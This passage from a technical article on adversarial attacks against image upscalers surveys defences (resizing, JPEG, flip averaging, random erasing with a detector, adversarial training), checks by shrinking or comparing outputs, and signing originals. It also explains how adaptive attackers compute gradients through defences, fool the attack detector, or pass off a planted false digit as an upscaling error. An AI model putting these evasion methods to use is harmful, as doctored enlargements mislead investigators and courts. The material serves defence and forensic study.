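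TGSR reduces the errors by using a small detector at each diffusion step to find text that is probably coming out wrong. It then pulls those areas toward the output of SwinIR, which doesn't use diffusion and leaves doubtful text blurred instead of inventing letters. This raised precision from 53.24 to 70.92 per cent and barely changed recall. On the smallest text, precision more than doubled but reached only 36.5 per cent, so most readings there were still wrong.

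Errors like these make a real attack hard to recognise from its result. Suppose an upscaler gets 400 of 1,000 number plates wrong by itself, and an attacker has altered one of the thousand. An investigator who finds a wrong plate would then have about a 1 in 400 chance of having found the attacked one. A false word in an enlarged picture is therefore very weak evidence of tampering, though it is good evidence that the upscaler is unreliable. An attacker could also pass off the false plate as an ordinary upscaling mistake.

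Someone who controls the enlargement can also select a convenient error, just as they could by running a sampling upscaler repeatedly and picking one result. Video gives them more errors to choose from, because each of the 300 frames in a ten-second clip may produce a different one, and changing the program's settings can produce others. Resch advises defence lawyers to ask whether the other side tried several settings and, if so, why it chose the version it presented.

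## Defences and ways to detect an attacked image

A perturbation depends on the exact pixel values of the small image, so the simplest defence is to change those values slightly before enlarging the image. Choi and colleagues tested this on EDSR in 2019 against their untargeted attack with a budget of 8/255. They shrank each attacked image by one pixel, resized it back and then enlarged it as usual. This raised the PSNR of the output on BSD100 from 16.14 to 25.01 dB, reducing the typical error from about 40 grey levels to 14.

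Resizing helps because it averages neighbouring pixels. When an image 100 pixels wide shrinks to 99, each new pixel near the middle falls halfway between two old ones, so a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel cancels out. Near the corners, the old and new pixels almost coincide, so the pattern survives. The protection would therefore be weakest for something like a time stamp in the corner of a frame.

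Choi and colleagues also tried averaging over flips and rotations. The program makes eight versions of the small image (four rotations, each with and without a flip), enlarges them all, undoes the flips and rotations, and averages the results. This raised EDSR's output to 23.47 dB, a typical error of about 17 levels, because a perturbation computed for one orientation loses much of its effect in the others. The method takes eight times the computation, but it slightly improves EDSR's ordinary output, which was its original purpose. It works less well for GAN-trained upscalers, because they may produce different hairs or grass in each version, and averaging would blur them.

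Neither method made EDSR as robust as the much smaller CARN-M is with no defence, so choosing a less sensitive upscaler is itself a defence.

### The cost on clean images

In their 2021 comparison of 16 networks, Choi and colleagues tested JPEG compression, random resizing, flips and rotations, training on attacked images, and bit reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels. JPEG lowered their vulnerability index the most, but the index stayed above 1, which means the networks still amplified the perturbation. The damage to EDSR's output images remained clearly visible under every defence.

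JPEG compression also degraded unattacked images the most. A classifier can usually recognise a dog in a slightly softened photograph, but an upscaler needs the faint detail that JPEG removes. Averaging over flips and rotations best preserved the quality of unattacked images, followed by training on attacked images. Choi and colleagues concluded that defences designed for classifiers are poorly suited to networks that produce images.

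### Erasing fine patterns only when necessary

One way to reduce this cost is to clean only the images that look attacked. Yue, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Real-World Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks*, built such a defence around an upscaler called CDC. A small detector first examines the waves that make up the image and turns on the cleaning only if the image looks attacked. The cleaning keeps the broad waves and randomly erases some of the finer ones, both in the image and in the features that the network computes along the way. (Yue and colleagues intend to erase the finest waves most often, but their printed formula, taken literally, keeps those most often.)

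Yue and colleagues also trained the network on attacked images. They tested it on 100 real photographs with a 10-step untargeted attack. They measured PSNR between each output and the true photograph, so a score of about 29 dB is normal.

| Version of CDC | Clean (dB) | Budget 4/255 (dB) | Budget 8/255 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.33 | 23.05 | 18.98 |
| Erasing above a fixed limit | 28.27 | 24.28 | 21.80 |
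| Random erasing | 28.56 | 25.81 | 23.97 |
| Training on attacked images | 29.27 | 23.78 | 22.13 |
| Random erasing and training | 28.45 | 27.67 | 26.73 |
| Random erasing, training and detector | 29.30 | 27.65 | 26.88 |

Erasing and training worked much better together than separately, but the combination lowered quality on clean photographs by 0.9 dB. Adding the detector recovered nearly all of that loss, so it must have let most clean images through. With the larger budget, the full defence beat the best of four existing methods, which included JPEG and random resizing, by 1.05 dB.

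The choice of upscaler again mattered a lot in the same experiments. CARN, a small network with no defence, scored 24.86 dB under an attack with a budget of 4/255, higher than the version of CDC trained on attacked images. On clean photographs, CARN scored only 0.4 dB below the undefended CDC.

A false alarm in this design only removes some fine detail. It would matter much more if an investigator treated a flagged image as evidence of tampering. If one image in a thousand is attacked and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean ones, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real attack.

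### Training the upscaler to react less

Adversarial training attacks a network while it is still learning. Each training step computes a perturbation that damages the network's current output, then adjusts the weights so that the network still produces the true photograph from the attacked image. In *Generalized Real-World Super-Resolution through Adversarial Robustness*, Castillo, Escobar and colleagues (2021) trained ESRGAN this way to handle unfamiliar camera noise, not to stop attackers. They started each perturbation from clumps of noise several pixels wide, because noise in real photographs tends to be clumped. They report that one network trained this way on clean photographs outperformed networks designed for particular kinds of noise.

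This training may need only a few attacked images to help. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* reports that training LIIF further on 8,000 clean images and 100 attacked ones lowered its score on Choi and colleagues' sensitivity index from 0.1645 to 0.1225. Further training on the clean images alone left the score at 0.1642, so the drop came from adding the attacked images. Quality on clean images rose by less than 0.02 dB at every scale factor.

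The paper doesn't report attacking the retrained network, so the only evidence that it became more robust is the 26 per cent fall in the index. If the damage fell by the same share, the PSNR of an attacked output would rise by about 2.6 dB, for example from 16.6 dB to 19.2 dB, and the picture would still be badly damaged.

*Adversarially Robust Deep Image Super-Resolution using Entropy Regularization* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that changes the training but doesn't use attacked images. During training, it adds random noise to the values in one of the network's later layers and penalises their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread. The network learns to use a few common values and ignore small differences between them, so a perturbation has less effect.

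One attack scrambles the network's internal values without considering the output. Against this attack, at a budget of 4/255, the new training raised the PSNR of the smaller EDSR's output from 31.65 to 41.03 dB, reducing the typical change from about 7 levels to 2. I-FGSM did more damage. The new training also helped five of the six upscalers against I-FGSM at every plotted budget, but it did not help CARN at 4/255.

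In *Robust Unpaired Single Image Super-Resolution of Faces*, Goswami and Rajagopalan (2022) trained an upscaler on spoiled faces chosen to be hard for it. They first trained a second network to add realistic blur and noise to clean faces, controlled by 64 random numbers. For each training face, their program looks for the numbers that cause the largest upscaling error. It tries 50 combinations, fits a simple curved surface to the resulting errors and calculates where that surface peaks. The upscaler then trains on the face spoiled using the numbers at that peak.

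On 15,000 poor-quality faces, this gave a Fréchet inception distance of 9.5, compared with 15.6 for the version that used PGD to find the worst blur and noise, and 78.9 for ESRGAN. This distance compares the statistics of the outputs with those of real photographs, and a lower value means more realistic pictures. But on clean faces, the PSNR was only 17.06 dB, compared with 19.25 dB for ESRGAN.

The distance is a poor measure of protection against steering. It is lower when outputs look like faces, so an attack that turned every man into a realistic woman might raise it only slightly. The training also covers the kinds of blur and noise that cameras produce, but not the worst change possible within a set limit on pixel changes.

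Adversarial training has a more basic limit. It trains the upscaler to produce the same output for every small image within the attack budget of a given one, even when the small version of a different scene also falls within that budget. It is therefore subject to the conflict between realism and robustness that Ohayon and colleagues proved for deterministic upscalers.

### Attackers who know about the defence

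An attacker who knows about a defence can include it in the gradient computation, which makes the attack adaptive. If *d* is the cleaning step, the user sees *f*(*d*(*x* + *δ*)) instead of *f*(*x* + *δ*). The attacker simply treats the two steps as one network and computes the gradient through both:

L = ‖ f(d(x + δ)) − t ‖

An attacker can easily compute gradients through resizing, because interpolation is a weighted average with a known gradient. The attacker can handle flips and rotations by averaging eight gradients, which takes eight times the computation. Rounding in JPEG is harder, because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. Attackers commonly apply real JPEG when computing the output but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. They handle random resizing or erasing by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

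Some defences would probably keep part of their effect against an adaptive attack. If resizing cancels an alternating pattern in the middle of the image, gradient-based optimisation can't restore it. The attacker then has to rely on broader patterns, which upscalers amplify less.

Few of the studies establish how much a defence helps against an attacker who knows about it. Choi and colleagues don't explain in their 2019 paper whether the attack took the resizing or the rotations into account, and they describe no adaptive attack in their 2021 comparison. Yue and colleagues note that early defences based on changing the input work only if the attacker doesn't know about them. Their own random erasing lets gradients through, and they trained the network on attacks computed with the erasing in place.

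Their detector is the more likely weak point. They did not attack it during training, and they don't report whether they attacked it in the final test. An attacker could add a term to the loss that makes the detector classify the image as clean. If that worked, the defence would skip the erasing and rely on training alone. At the larger budget, CDC scored 22.13 dB with training alone and 26.88 dB with the full defence. The difference roughly indicates what the attacker could gain, though the real gain might be smaller because the extra term would also restrict the perturbation.

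Defences built into the weights are easier to test fairly, because gradients computed on the retrained network include the defence's effect. Choi and colleagues' I-FGSM test of their 2020 method appears to have used such gradients, which makes it better evidence than the tests of resizing and JPEG.

Even an adaptive attack can overstate how well a defence works if it stops too early. In *RefSR-Adv*, the upscaler DATSR lost 5.6 dB after 10 steps, 10.6 dB after 50 and 12.0 dB after 100. *CosPGD* (2023) reports a similar effect in networks that remove blur. Under ordinary PGD, one such network, NAFNet, looked about as robust as a simpler network until the attack had run for 20 steps, while the CosPGD attack revealed the difference after three. Yue and colleagues tested their defence with 10 steps, which may have been too few to find its limits.

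### Defences against a chosen picture

None of these studies reports testing its defence against an attack with a chosen target. Choi and colleagues presented both the altered score card and the resizing defence in their 2019 paper, but they give defence results only for the untargeted attack on EDSR. Resizing the altered score card by one pixel before giving it to ESRGAN would have shown whether the upscaled image still contained the 89.

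Resizing or compressing an attacked image may or may not stop the attack. A targeted perturbation has to change many output pixels together in the right way, so even slight resizing might spoil the effect. But part of the perturbation may be a broad change that makes the small image look more like the target, and resizing and compression would leave that part largely intact.

The existing PSNR figures don't show whether a defence restores the original number, because an otherwise perfect picture with a false digit could also score the 25.01 dB that EDSR reaches after resizing. A better test would count how many people read the original number after the defence. Counting how often the false number disappears is not enough, because a defence can smear a false 9 without making the original 7 readable.

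### Shrinking the output to check it

A user can also check the upscaler's output without changing the upscaler. The most direct check is to shrink the output to the input's size and compare the two. If they differ by more than usual, the output contains something that the input doesn't support.

If an attack makes the upscaler draw a stroke 160 levels darker than its surroundings and wide enough to fill a whole low-resolution pixel, a budget of 16/255 lets the attacker darken that input pixel by at most 16 levels. The shrunken output will be at least 144 levels darker than the attacked input there, which is easy to detect. But a line one pixel wide and 60 levels darker than its surroundings darkens the shrunken pixel by only 15 levels, and the attacker can darken the input pixel by exactly that amount.

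The user should compare pixel by pixel, or at least area by area, because an average over the whole image can hide large local errors. If 20 pixels in a 100 by 100 image are wrong by 144 levels, the root-mean-square error over the whole image is only 6.4 levels. This gives a PSNR of about 32 dB, which passes Choi and colleagues' 30 dB threshold for visually identical images.

A perfectly consistent upscaler always passes the check, even when someone has altered the input, because its output shrinks back to whatever it received. The check is therefore useless with Bahat and Michaeli's wrapper, which guarantees perfect consistency. With other upscalers, an attacker who knows about the check can add the mismatch to the loss and search for an output that passes. The check still restricts this attacker, because any output that passes must obey the consistency limit, which rules out the broad,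 dark strokes.

The usefulness of this check depends on its tolerance. An investigator seldom knows exactly how a camera blurred, sharpened and compressed the scene, so the shrinking step is a guess. Many upscalers also deliberately remove noise. A perfect restoration of one of Ohayon and colleagues' noisy faces would differ from its input by more than the attacker's budget at many pixels. A tolerance loose enough to accept that restoration would also accept many attacked images.

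No published study appears to have measured how often this check catches attacked images or wrongly rejects clean ones. Both rates would be easy to measure using existing attacks.

### Comparing several enlargements

A second upscaler can help reveal an attack, because perturbations often transfer poorly between models. In Choi and colleagues' transfer tests, images attacked to damage ESRGAN's output changed it by about 85 levels, but changed EDSR's output by about 9 and CARN-M's by about 4. An investigator who enlarged such an image with all three would notice that something was wrong with ESRGAN's version.

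A false digit would be harder to spot, because upscalers also disagree about ordinary images. Comparing what people can read in each picture makes more sense than comparing pixels. Bicubic interpolation is useful to include because an attack limited to 16 levels per pixel can't change its output by more than 25 levels. If ESRGAN shows a broad black stroke where the bicubic version shows plain background, the stroke needs an explanation. The comparison is of little use for fine detail, because upscalers are designed to add detail that bicubic interpolation can't.

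Agreement between upscalers is weaker evidence than disagreement, because an attacker can add together the losses for several upscalers and look for one perturbation that steers them all. This gets harder with each additional upscaler, since the limit on the perturbation's size stays the same. Even without an attacker, upscalers trained on similar photographs may make the same mistake.

A user can run a diffusion upscaler repeatedly on the same image and compare the results. This is a good way to find out that an image has more than one reading, but it may take many runs. If the correct number appears in 5 per cent of runs, 20 runs will miss it about 36 per cent of the time. A user would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

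Repeated sampling is less reliable for detecting an attack. If the attacker computed the perturbation over many random draws, every run may show the same false number. The agreement then shows only that the upscaler is very likely to produce that number from the altered file. With a deterministic upscaler, a user can get some variation by shifting the small image slightly or adding faint noise, but this is also less reliable against an attacker who expects it.

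### Keeping and signing the original

All these checks are for files of unknown history. Keeping the original and enlarging that is much easier. A perturbation added to a later copy then has no effect on the result, and if the copy has not been processed in any other way, subtracting the original from it reveals the perturbation.

To prove that a file is the original, an organisation can record its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a completely different hash. A camera can also sign the hash with a secret key, so anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since the camera signed it.

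A signature doesn't reveal tampering that happened before the file was signed, so it will be valid for a picture of a sticker in front of the lens or an image altered inside a compromised camera. Harmless processing also breaks a signature. If an investigator exports a clip, crops a frame and saves it as a JPEG, the new file no longer matches the signature. The investigator therefore needs to keep the signed file and record each later step, including the upscaler's version, its settings and any random numbers, so that another expert can repeat the enlargement, which the forensic analysts in *Puloka* could not do.

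The protection has to cover every input to the upscaler. Signing only the small image does not protect against an altered reference photograph, which is the attack in *RefSR-Adv*. The paper suggests recompressing the reference, rejecting references that match the scene suspiciously, and training on attacked references, but it tests none of these. Signing the reference photograph too would protect against tampering after capture, but not if the attacker supplied the photograph.

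The upscaler needs to be checked as well as the image. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, the attack is in the network's weights, so it works on an authentic, correctly signed image. A user who records a hash of the weights can detect a later substitution. The hash doesn't help if the attacker published the altered upscaler, because it will match the published file.
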